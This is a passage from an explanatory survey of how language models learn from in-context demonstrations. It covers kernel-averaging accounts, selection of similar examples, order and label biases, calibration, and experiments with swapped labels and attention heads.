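Now suppose the prompt contains one similar example with a score of 2 and 100 dissimilar examples with a score of 0 each. The similar example has a weight of 7.39/107.39, or about 0.07, and the dissimilar ones share the remaining 0.93. To outweigh them, the similar example would need a score above ln 100, or about 4.6. Tripling every score would raise its score to 6 and its weight to 0.80. The formula doesn't fix the scale of the scores, so it can't determine by itself whether many weak matches will outweigh a strong one.

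The labels of the dissimilar examples also matter. If 50 of the 100 were "good" and 50 were "bad", they would cancel out, and the similar example's label, "good", would win with 0.53 of the weight. Dissimilar examples outweigh a similar one only when most of them share a different answer, as the compliant examples in a many-shot jailbreak do.

### Evidence from GPT-J

Han and colleagues made the best-known argument that language models compute such an average, and published a revised version in 2025 as *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective*.

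Their theory treats text as the output of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unobserved states and emits tokens that depend on the current state. Each task corresponds to a starting state. A prompt is a series of demonstrations of one task, divided by separators, and an ideal predictor uses Bayes' rule to infer the task from the prompt.

The proof assumes that after each separator the process returns to the same task with at least some minimum probability, and that the demonstrations distinguish the tasks clearly enough to make up for the confusion that separators introduce. Under these assumptions, the gap between the Bayesian prediction and the kernel average has two parts. One part shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The other doesn't depend on n and is larger when the task's inputs differ more from the pretraining text.

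This proof uses a plain inner product as its kernel, without the exponential in softmax attention. The theorem therefore shows that an average over demonstrations can approximate Bayesian inference, but not that softmax attention computes that average.

For each attention head in GPT-J, Han and colleagues took the highest attention weight within a demonstration as that demonstration's similarity. They averaged the demonstrations' labels, weighted by similarity, and compared the top-scoring label with the model's own answer. On film-review sentiment, the best head's label matched the model's answer 89.2% of the time and the true label 86.4%.

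GPT-J itself was right 80.5% of the time on this task. If the head and the model had made unrelated mistakes, they would have agreed in only about 72% of cases. They evidently made many of the same mistakes, which is better evidence for averaging than the head's accuracy alone.

However, Han and colleagues picked this head from GPT-J's 448 after seeing the scores, and the results varied by task. The head that did best overall reproduced between 62% and 82% of outputs across six tasks. A head's attention can also point to the right answer when the model doesn't give it. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, averaging with the best head's weights gave the right answer 97% of the time, while the model was right only 38% of the time.

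The kind of similarity also mattered. Han and colleagues tried the same averaging with similarities from two standard sentence encoders, models that turn a sentence into a vector, and got 50% and 52% accuracy on film reviews, no better than guessing. They conjectured that GPT-J instead treats two inputs as similar if it would predict similar next tokens after each one alone. Attention correlated only modestly with this measure, although the heads with higher correlations tended to be the ones that reproduced the model's answers. Han and colleagues suggest that next-token predictions lose some of the information the kernel uses. This is plausible, but the similarity measure remains only partly identified.

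Later theory makes the match between softmax attention and kernel regression exact, though for a different kind of network. In *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) construct a transformer that performs Gaussian kernel regression exactly. Its early layers compute the squared distance from the query to each example, and a final softmax layer averages the answers. They also trained transformers to predict the values of smooth functions from examples, and the attention scores in the last layer correlated strongly with a Gaussian kernel.

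The analysis also gives a rate of improvement. With enough training functions, the squared error falls roughly as n^(−2α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of examples, α measures the smoothness of the function, and d is the number of dimensions in which the inputs actually vary. For α = 1, halving the error takes four times as many examples when d = 2 and 32 times as many when d = 8. These networks saw only numerical examples during training. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* points out that a language model's design doesn't enforce kernel structure, so any such structure has to emerge in training.

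### Choosing examples near the query

Averaging by similarity implies that demonstrations close to the query should work better than random ones. *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) includes a comparison on Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google. The scores below are for three classification tasks:

| Demonstrations | Subjective or objective? | Positive or negative? | Grammatical or not? |
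|---|---|---|---|
| 1 random | 45.0 | 51.2 | 37.5 |
| 1 similar | 48.1 | 52.2 | 40.5 |
| 2 random | 62.3 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| 2 similar | 82.5 | 78.5 | 62.5 |
| 10 random | 50.3 | 68.2 | 50.2 |
| 10 similar | 86.2 | 85.5 | 69.8 |

Choosing demonstrations similar to the query added between 17 and 36 points with ten demonstrations, but at most three points with one. The small gain with one is odd if the model averages labels, because it would then output that demonstration's label. Its score would be the share of queries whose most similar example has the same label, which is probably well above half for tasks where similar examples help so much.

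Gao and Gao's switch may explain the jump from one similar demonstration to two. In the models they studied, lookup turned on only after some label had occurred twice, so a single demonstration could not trigger it. But they studied other models, and nobody has looked for the switch in this experiment.

Similarity is much less useful for problems that take several steps of reasoning. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two predictions they derived from what they call the retrieval hypothesis: similar demonstrations should help more as their number grows, and they should consistently do better than dissimilar or unselected ones. For each query, they ranked the available questions by similarity using a separate encoder, then built one prompt from the most similar questions and another from the least similar. They averaged the results over five models with 7 to 14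 billion parameters.

Similar demonstrations worked consistently better than dissimilar ones on BANKING77, where the model sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories. They worked consistently worse than dissimilar or unselected ones on geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, where each demonstration included a worked solution. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) also reports that, on school mathematics problems, worked solutions to similar questions were not reliably better than solutions to random ones, and were significantly worse in some settings.

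Chung and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the question from the method used to solve it. Two geometry problems can use nearly the same words but need different solutions, so examples with similar questions may introduce conflicting steps. A defender of retrieval could reply that the model compares solution methods, which an encoder that reads only the questions would miss. That may be true, but it changes the similarity measure after the result is known. Testing it would require defining similarity of method first and then rerunning the comparison.

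A more basic difficulty for retrieval is that the right answer is rarely among the demonstrated ones, as in the prompt about capital cities. The model could at most retrieve steps of a solution, and it would still have to apply them to new numbers.

Adding more worked examples does not always help. Chung and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes got worse at mathematics as they added examples, while models trained to reason at length before answering generally improved. One of these, Qwen3-14B, solved 66.2% of geometry problems with 16 examples and 73.1% with 128, but 65.8% with 128 when its reasoning mode was switched off. Reasoning would probably have helped with fewer examples too, so comparing the two modes doesn't isolate how the model uses the examples.

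Selection matters less when prompts hold hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin et al., 2025) notes that random selection then performs about as well as other strategies. This may be because a large random sample will usually include some examples close to the query.

Golchin and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini Pro and Flash models with a few demonstrations similar to the query and a much larger random set that stayed the same for every query. This mixture consistently did better than random selection alone. The similar examples evidently still had an effect among the many random ones, which suggests either that the models weight close matches heavily or that the random examples' effects mostly cancelled out. The position of the similar examples may also have helped. The random set was cached, meaning that the model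 reused its earlier computations on it. Caching normally requires the cached text to come first, so the similar examples would have been nearest to the query.

Criteria other than similarity can also beat random selection. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that in-context learning and fine-tuning need similar data, which is close to the implicit-gradient account. Its method chooses demonstrations by the gradients they would contribute to learning. These demonstrations did about 2% better than random ones on five commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The gain is small, but it shows that a selection method can work without being evidence for the retrieval account.

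### Why order is a problem

Shuffling the demonstrations leaves a plain weighted average unchanged, because a sum is the same in any order. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four film-review sentences, two positive and two negative, on versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Accuracy was above 85% with some orders but around 50%, the level of guessing, with others.

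Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found the same with the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. They drew ten sets of four examples and tested every order of each set. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%, and order sometimes mattered more than the choice of examples.

On some tasks, the order of the examples affected larger models' accuracy less. In Lu and colleagues' sentiment experiments, the standard deviation of accuracy across orderings was 10.8 percentage points for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 0.6 for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But when the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, GPT-3's standard deviation was still 7.3 points.

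To produce order effects, the average needs an extra term. The simplest option is to add a bonus bⱼ to each score, depending only on the demonstration's position:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ + bⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ + bᵢ)

Here sⱼ is the similarity score. If two positive examples are followed by two negative ones, all equally similar to the query, each label gets half the weight when there is no bonus. A bonus of 1 for the last two positions raises the weight on "negative" to 0.73.

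Any bonus for late positions would have to differ from model to model, even within one family, because a similar bonus should make the same patterns of labels work well in every model. Lu and colleagues compared the six ways of arranging two positive and two negative labels and found no pattern that did well across models. One order of examples gave 88.7% accuracy in the largest GPT-2 model but 51.6% in the next largest. Between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, the rank correlation of the 24 orders was only 0.05.

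Order could also affect the similarities. A language model processes text from left to right, so the vectors it computes for the third demonstration depend on the first two. Changing the order may therefore change the keys and values. Allowing for this is realistic, but it makes the account much harder to test, because the kernel would no longer depend only on the query and one example.

Order effects are also hard to explain with the simplest latent-task account. If the examples are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities, and the product is the same in any order. The implicit-gradient account fits order effects more easily, because a model that learns from examples one after another can end up in a different state if their order changes. But this alone doesn't predict which orders will be good.

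### Majority labels, recent labels and common words

Zhao and colleagues traced much of the instability to three biases. GPT-3 favoured answers that appeared often in the prompt, appeared near the end of the prompt, or were common in the model's pretraining text.

Averaging implies a bias towards frequent answers. If three of four equally similar demonstrations are positive, "positive" gets 0.75 of the weight whatever the query is. GPT-3 showed this bias on a fact-retrieval task with four demonstrations. It repeated one of the demonstrated answers in 50.2% of cases, although one of them was correct in only 24.7%.

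The bias is strongest with one demonstration, where an average can only return that demonstration's label. On a task with 14 topics, mean accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues found that such drops occurred because the model frequently repeated the demonstrated label. But a pure average would have given that label for every query and been right about 7% of the time, so the model was evidently still using knowledge from its weights.

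A latent-task account can explain the majority-label bias as easily as averaging can. If three of four examples are positive, it is reasonable to infer that the task has mostly positive cases. The bias therefore doesn't favour averaging over Bayesian updating.

The last example can override the majority label. When three positive examples came before one negative example, GPT-3 answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time. If all four examples were equally similar to the query, the last would need a positional bonus above ln 3, or about 1.1, to outweigh the other three. In the fact-retrieval task, GPT-3 repeated the answers from the first and second examples about 8 percentage points more often than it should have, the answer from the third 14 points more often, and the answer from the fourth 16 points more often.

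The preference for common words must come from the model's weights rather than from the demonstrations. On the 14-topic task, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although both were equally frequent in the test set. Across all the topics, how often the model chose a label had a correlation of 0.67 with how common that label was on the web. Zhao and colleagues measured this correlation without any demonstrations. A kernel average has nothing to average in that case, so an averaging account has to add the bias separately.

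The format of the examples also affects accuracy. Zhao and colleagues wrote the same sentiment task in several formats, including questions and answers, a conversation and a web page. Some formats worked better than others on average, but accuracy varied widely with the choice of examples in every format. Han and colleagues say their theory explains sensitivity to format. But in the averaging formula, format can affect the output only by changing the vectors that determine the similarities, and the formula doesn't predict which format will work best.

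### Calibration with an empty input

To correct for these biases, Zhao and colleagues replaced the query with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". In one example, the prompt contained a negative review followed by a positive one. An unbiased model should give each label a 50% probability, but GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%.

Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a real review gets 60% for "positive" and 40% for "negative". Dividing by the empty-input probabilities, 0.618 and 0.382, gives 0.97 and 1.05, so the calibrated answer is "negative". Calibration in effect raises the threshold for answering "positive" from 50% to 61.8%. It raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

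The empty input also tests averaging. It should be about equally similar to both reviews, so a plain average would give 50% for each label and can't explain the extra 11.8 points. A positional bonus of 0.48 for the last example could explain them, but so could a general preference for the word "positive". Reversing the two reviews would help to distinguish these explanations, because recency would then favour "negative".

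### Attention heads as a learned similarity measure

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, looked for the source of these biases inside GPT-J and Llama-7B. The models had to label sentences "foo" or "bar" after seeing two examples of each. In each model, Yu and Ananiadou identified the six attention heads that mattered most for answering "foo" and the six for "bar".

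Disabling the six heads for the correct label reduced average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the models were choosing the other label rather than simply failing to use the examples. When Yu and Ananiadou disabled Llama's "foo" heads, accuracy fell from 86% to almost zero on queries whose answer was "foo" and rose from 89.0% to 99.2% on queries whose answer was "bar". The heads behaved like votes for particular labels, as a weighted average over labels requires.

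Yu and Ananiadou compare the query and key matrices to two networks that jointly learn a similarity measure. One network processes the new input and the other processes the demonstrations, and training both gives related items similar vectors. In a small example with GPT-2, they used words for feelings and numbers as inputs. The words closest to a key vector at the label of "two" included "three", "twelve" and "thirds". A head with such keys could match "one" to other numbers.

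They then tested whether this mechanism produces the majority-label bias. Removing one of the two "foo" examples reduced total attention to "foo" labels in the "foo" heads and increased attention to "bar" labels in the "bar" heads. This was almost inevitable, because softmax weights always add up to one. A more informative result is that strengthening the signal from the rarer label reduced the bias by 29% in Llama and 15% in GPT-J, although the bias in GPT-J grew on one of the five datasets.

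For recency, Yu and Ananiadou removed the contribution of position from the same heads. The attention scores then varied about 40% less between different orders, but accuracy varied only 23% less in Llama and 11% less in GPT-J. Most of the order effect remained, and they attribute it to earlier layers, which gather information from the examples before these heads compare them. A positional term in the final average therefore explains a small part of the order effect.

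### Order effects in newer models

The order of examples still affects newer models' accuracy, though usually by only a few points. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 nano and 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. For each task they used ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. They calculated how much accuracy varied when they reordered a fixed set, and how much it varied when they changed the set but kept the ordering rule.

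| | Standard deviation from order | Standard deviation from selection |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.97 points | 2.25 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.19 points | 1.55 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.57 points | 2.62 points |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.34 points | 1.98 points |

The effect of order was nearly as large as the effect of selection, and in GPT-5 nano it was larger. On mathematics problems, selection had the larger effect by a clearer margin. If models computed a plain average, the order column would contain only zeros. Li and colleagues drew their sets at random, so their figures for selection don't show whether similar examples work best.

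These deviations are much smaller than most of those from 2021, but Li and colleagues used 8 to 28 demonstrations per prompt, while Lu and colleagues mostly used four. Li and colleagues did not test the full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model, so their results provide little evidence about the most capable systems.

The direction of the bias may also differ between models. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites a study in which ChatGPT mostly favoured labels listed earlier, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. The formula can fit both findings because its positional bonus can be larger for either early or late positions, but it doesn't predict which direction the bias will take.

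Chung and colleagues tested five random orders of each set of demonstrations. As they added demonstrations, accuracy in classification varied little between orders, but accuracy in reasoning tasks varied more, both in an ordinary model and in one trained to reason. Averaging with a mild positional bonus can explain the classification result, because each label usually appears in both early and late positions in a long shuffled prompt. It doesn't explain why order matters more in reasoning tasks as the number of worked solutions grows.

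Chung and colleagues propose that worked solutions act more like a course of study, in which each example prepares the model for the next. They tested this by ordering examples so that the subject changed gradually. On one mathematics task with 64 demonstrations, this raised accuracy by 5.42 points. The gain supports their view over plain averaging, but it doesn't establish that the model is learning in sequence.

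### What averaging predicted in advance

Averaging alone explains why similar examples help and why models are biased towards frequent labels. But both effects were already known when Han and colleagues' paper appeared in 2023. As Yu and Ananiadou note, researchers had recommended the closest neighbours as demonstrations in 2021, and Zhao and colleagues measured the majority-label bias in the same year. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, explaining these effects counts towards accuracy but not fruitfulness.

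Chung and colleagues' later comparison was a fairer test because they stated what retrieval implied and then measured it on several kinds of task. The implication held for banking questions but not for the three reasoning tasks.

The original theory did not cover order effects, and Han and colleagues listed them among the open problems. Researchers who already knew about recency added the positional term later. Because the term has a separate bonus for every position, with different values for each model, it could fit a wide range of results. To make it predictive, researchers could estimate the bonuses from some orders of a prompt and use them to forecast accuracy on the others.

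Some evidence already suggests that such a forecast would fall short. A bonus that only favours certain labels would shift the answers to every query in the same direction, and contextual calibration should remove most of that shift. Zhao and colleagues found that calibration made accuracy more stable. When Lu and colleagues applied it to every order of their examples in GPT-2, accuracy improved, but the differences between orders remained large.

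## Flipped and false labels

Wrong labels can distinguish between accounts of in-context learning that make the same predictions when the labels are right. If a prompt swaps "good" and "bad" in every demonstration, a model that takes a weighted average of the demonstrations' labels will swap its answers too, while a model that uses the demonstrations only to recognise a familiar task should keep giving its usual answers.

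Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on a task with two equally common labels. The accounts then predict the following accuracies, scored against the true labels or, in the last row, against the invented rule:

| Labels in the demonstrations | Averaging only | Task recognition only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 80% |
| Random | 50% | 80% |
| All swapped | 20% | 80% |
| Invented words, used consistently | 80% | 50% |

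In the last row, a model that only recognises the task has to guess, because it learned no connection between "foo" and praise in training. The behaviour of real models doesn't match either column.

### Random labels

The results of the first large experiment were close to what task recognition predicts. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. They scored each model both by the probability of the label given the input and by the probability of the input given the label. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks.

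Labels that were always wrong did little more damage in most cases. On multiple-choice tasks, GPT-J kept 97% of the gain from correct demonstrations. On classification tasks, it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no demonstrations.

Other changes to the prompt reduced performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the demonstrated inputs with sentences from an unrelated source, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when they scored models by the probability of the label. They concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model which labels are possible, what kind of text to expect and how to format the answer.

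Han and colleagues concede that averaging alone can't explain these results. But even with correct labels, some of the models did barely better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, so random labels couldn't lower their accuracy much there.

### Flipped labels and model size

Unlike random labels, which a model may ignore because they contradict each other, consistently swapped labels define a rule that it could learn. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped a growing share of the labels in six two-label tasks, with 16 demonstrations per label. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model with 90% accuracy before the swap would drop to 10% if it fully adopted the swapped labels.

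The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5% when all the labels in the prompt were swapped. Fully adopting the swapped labels would have lowered it to 9.7%, so the model showed about 84% of that drop. Google's PaLM models dropped as low as 31%. Smaller models mostly stayed at or above chance, as did every model in the original GPT-3 family, including the largest. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with scale. The evidence that size is the cause comes mainly from PaLM, whose versions differ only in size. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its later models, which may also have differed in other ways.

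Small models may have failed to follow the flipped labels because they relied on the labels' usual meanings, or because they were bad at learning any new mapping from inputs to labels. The second explanation has some support, since small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored near chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters, and well above chance only with 540 billion.

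Instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model on tasks phrased as instructions) better distinguishes the two explanations. With invented labels, the tuned version of the smallest PaLM model scored 9.6 points higher than the original, so it had become better at learning mappings from the prompt. Yet no tuned PaLM model scored below chance with swapped labels. If the models only averaged labels, better lookup would have made them follow the swap more closely. The tuning must also have strengthened the labels' ordinary meanings.

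*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored models' ability to follow swapped labels, even though the training data contained none. So how closely a model follows the prompt depends partly on what its training rewarded.

### What accuracy hides

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao et al., 2023) proposes that in-context learning combines two abilities. In task recognition, the model identifies a known task and applies what it already knows, which works even without correct labels. In task learning, the model picks up mappings it did not see in pretraining. In GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, task learning improved with model size and with more demonstrations, but task recognition did not improve with either. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*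 (Wang, Tang et al., 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

A simple sum shows how the two could produce both Min and colleagues' results and Wei and colleagues'. The log-odds of an answer are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. Suppose that prior knowledge adds 2 to the log-odds of the correct label, and that the demonstrations add or subtract an amount that depends on their labels:

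| Labels | Prior knowledge | Demonstrations | Total | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 3 | 5 | 99% |
| Random | 2 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Swapped, weak lookup | 2 | −1 | 1 | 73% |
| Swapped, strong lookup | 2 | −3 | −1 | 27% |

Random labels don't change the model's preferred answer, so accuracy stays the same. But the probability of that answer falls from 99% to 88%, and its negative log-likelihood rises from 0.007 to 0.13 nats. An experimenter who records only accuracy would conclude that the labels had no effect.

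*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) found this kind of hidden effect. It tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with every number of demonstrations that fitted into the prompt. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, random labels lowered the average log-likelihood of the label predictions on all nine tasks. The drop was 0.80 nats for news topics, 0.51 for film reviews and 0.04 for one of the paraphrase tasks. It was greater with longer prompts and in larger models. The paper points out that Min and colleagues mostly used 16 demonstrations and tested only one model above 20 billion parameters.

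Another experiment used a task that no model could have seen in training. Two of the researchers supplied private messages they had sent each other, and the models had to say who wrote each one. All but one of the models did better than guessing. A model may have a general notion of authorship, but it could learn these two people's styles only from the prompt, so task recognition alone does not explain the result.

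With swapped labels, the models learned to give the swapped answer more often than chance. Kossen and colleagues say this contradicts Wei and colleagues' claim that small models don't change their predictions. But the models remained less certain than they were with ordinary labels, and the gap in certainty levelled off as demonstrations accumulated. With the arbitrary labels "A" and "B", the models learned both assignments about equally easily. They learned them more slowly than the ordinary labels but faster than the swapped ones, as we would expect from the sum above.

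The levelling-off fits an average combined with prior knowledge better than it fits simple Bayesian updating. Once nearly all of an average's weight is on swapped labels, more demonstrations can barely increase their share, so a strong enough prior would keep some influence permanently. In simple Bayesian updating, each independent example adds evidence, which eventually outweighs any prior. This comparison assumes that the levelling-off would persist in longer prompts, which Kossen and colleagues could not test because they had already filled the models' context windows.

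They also changed the rule partway through a prompt. Some prompts had ordinary labels followed by an equal number of swapped ones, some had the reverse order, and some alternated between the two. Neither a plain average nor simple Bayesian updating depends on order, so neither predicts any difference between these prompts, but the models favoured whichever rule they had seen last. This preference is a stronger form of the recency bias that Zhao and colleagues measured, because the later examples changed which rule the models followed, not just which label they preferred.

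### Longer prompts and newer models

In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues gave models far more demonstrations with permuted labels. The task was to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative after the three labels had been swapped around. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) later fitted a Bayesian model to this task in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, cites the 2024 study for the finding that many demonstrations can overcome a model's biases, while Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, cites it for the finding that smaller models struggle even with hundreds. If both summaries are right, Kossen and colleagues' plateau is a limit of particular models and prompt lengths rather than of in-context learning in general.

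Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and up to eight demonstrations. On sentiment tasks, swapping the label of one demonstration lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points, and the loss grew steadily as more labels were swapped. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.5% with eight correct labels to 47.4% with eight swapped ones.

Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot learn swapped labels, mainly because a measure called the semantic override rate was exactly zero. But this measure counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped label, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model. The accuracy figures show that eight swapped examples took the model about halfway to the new rule, but not how much further more examples would have taken it.

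The tasks with more than two labels are more informative because a wrong answer isn't necessarily the demonstrated label. On news topics with four possible labels, the model gave the true label 43.9% of the time and the permuted label 20.8%. The permuted label made up 37% of its mistakes, only slightly more than the third expected from choosing wrong labels at random. With so few demonstrations, the permuted labels disrupted the model's answers more than they taught it the permuted mapping.

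On one task, demonstrations improved accuracy even when all their labels were wrong. Asked whether two questions were duplicates, the model was right 40.6% of the time without demonstrations, 71.6% with eight demonstrations whose labels were swapped, and 78.4% with correct labels. If the model had averaged the swapped labels, its accuracy would have fallen. It evidently learned something about the task or the format from the demonstrations that outweighed their wrong labels.

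Swapped labels also test the implicit-gradient account. If reading examples acted like fine-tuning on them, both should perform about equally well when the labels are swapped. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) compares the two on the task of judging whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. With "yes" and "no" swapped, in-context learning did very badly and fine-tuning did significantly better. This result is consistent with the account if reading examples amounts to only a small amount of fine-tuning, but its proponents then have to specify how much.

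Models may not need attention to follow swapped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) includes Mamba2-1.3B, a state-space model that has no attention heads and instead compresses earlier text into a running summary. On tasks that required understanding a passage, it learned swapped answers with much the same learning curve as the transformers. A state-space model may have its own way to look things up, but the softmax formula doesn't describe it. Following swapped labels is therefore weak evidence for attention-based retrieval unless researchers also look inside the model.

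Liu's experiments come closest to the averaging column. Liu gave six models (0.8 to 8 billion parameters) descriptions of dogs and cats. When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", the models recognised at most 12% of dogs, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. Like the majority-label bias, this result fits both averaging and the latent-task account.

Liu then drew the labels from five nonsense words. Four models assigned these words 42–67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu regards this as inconsistent with the latent-task account because the nonsense words correspond to no known concept, but that conclusion is too strong. A model could easily have learned the pattern "Answer with one of the words listed" in pretraining.

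Averaging the demonstrations' labels can't produce a label that isn't in the prompt, so a version with four animals is evidence that the models do more than average. When no demonstration had the label "dog", Llama-3.2-1B still gave "dog" a probability of 35% on descriptions of dogs, and Qwen3-8B gave it 41%. A single correct demonstration just before the query raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same demonstration at the start of the prompt had no effect. If all eight demonstrations were equally similar to the query, the last would need a positional bonus above ln 7, or about 1.9, to outweigh the other seven combined.

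Neither Krishna Kumar nor Liu tested models trained to reason at length before answering. These models could write out the swapped rule and then apply it, so the results may not hold for them.

### Reading answers layer by layer

If a model combines prior knowledge with labels from the prompt, the two might show up at different stages of its processing. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) looked for this in 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters, using 14 text-classification datasets.

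For each prompt, Halawi and colleagues permuted the labels so that every class had a wrong one. In a task about news, for example, every business story might be labeled "science" and every science story "world". Inputs of the same class always had the same wrong label, so the prompt followed a consistent rule. They generated 1,000 prompts per dataset and varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 40. In two-label tasks, they counted an answer as correct if the true label's probability was above its median for the dataset, so that a constant preference for one label would not affect the score.

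With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 0.28 lower with permuted labels than with correct ones. It was 0.15 lower with random labels and 0.12 lower when half the labels were correct and half permuted. In a two-label task, averaging predicts that permuting every label lowers accuracy twice as much as permuting half, which is fairly close to these results. An account in which each wrong label adds a little influence would predict something similar.

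The model also copied the wrong labels, rather than just making random errors. In tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the permuted label about twice as often with 40 demonstrations as it had at the start. Krishna Kumar's model showed no such preference on news topics, but its prompt had only eight demonstrations.

To find out when the wrong answer appears, Halawi and colleagues used a method called the logit lens. A transformer normally computes the score of every possible next token from the residual stream after its last layer, L:

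scores = W · LayerNorm(h_L)

Here h_L is the residual stream at the final position, LayerNorm rescales it, and the matrix W converts it into one score per token. The logit lens applies the same steps to h_ℓ, the residual stream after an earlier layer ℓ. The result is the answer the model would give if it skipped all later layers.

In the early layers, correct and permuted demonstrations led to similar accuracy. In later layers, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with permuted ones. Halawi and colleagues defined the critical layer as the one where the accuracy gap first reaches half of its final size. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on all but two datasets. With permuted labels, stopping after layer 16 gave better answers on all but one dataset than running the whole model, an effect they call overthinking.

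They then removed different parts of GPT-J after layer 16:

| Removed after layer 16 | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, permuted labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5% | 37.4% | 28.1 points |
| Multi-layer perceptrons | 65.8% | 38.0% | 27.9 points |
| Attention heads | 64.5% | 47.6% | 16.9 points |
| Whole layers | 64.0% | 47.7% | 16.3 points |

Removing the heads helped almost as much as removing whole layers, and removing the perceptrons did almost nothing, as expected if the errors come from copying. The effect was weaker in other models. In GPT-2 XL, removing late heads raised accuracy with permuted labels from 42.0% to 46.1%. In GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 45.2% to 44.4%, so the late heads did not explain its errors.

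Liu saw a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-1B. The middle layers favoured "dog" on nearly all dog queries, even when every demonstration had the label "cat", and the preference disappeared by layer 14. But Liu scored only dog queries, so the result would have been the same if the middle layers favoured "dog" for every input. Halawi and colleagues' scoring is less vulnerable to this.

### False induction heads

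Halawi and colleagues next looked for the heads responsible, using a toy task in which the model sorts words into plants, sports and animals. If the prompt labels "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport", a head that copies by similarity should attend to those labels when the query is "beet" and raise the probability of "sport".

They call such a head a false induction head and require it to have three properties. It attends to labels in earlier demonstrations, it prefers labels that follow inputs of the same class as the query, and it raises the probability of the labels it attends to. A single score covers the first two:

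score = A_same − A_other / (number of labels − 1)

A_same is the head's total attention to labels that follow inputs of the query's class, and A_other is its total attention to the other labels. With three possible labels, a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on same-class labels and 0.2 on the others scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. The score is about zero if the head's attention doesn't depend on class and the classes are equally common. Unlike the prefix-matching score for random tokens, this score can detect a head that matches by meaning. In all the models examined, scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layers.

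Halawi and colleagues set the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, to zero. This cut the gap between correct and permuted prompts by an average of 38.9% over the 14 datasets, while accuracy with correct demonstrations fell by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely helped, and sometimes widened the gap. To check the third property, they applied the logit lens to each head's output. On the toy task, the five heads raised the permuted label's score by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04.

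This is good evidence for retrieval by copying. Halawi and colleagues chose the heads using a toy task about vegetables and sports, then predicted that removing them would help on 14 unrelated datasets. On average it did, though they did not predict the size of the effect.

### The rest of the gap

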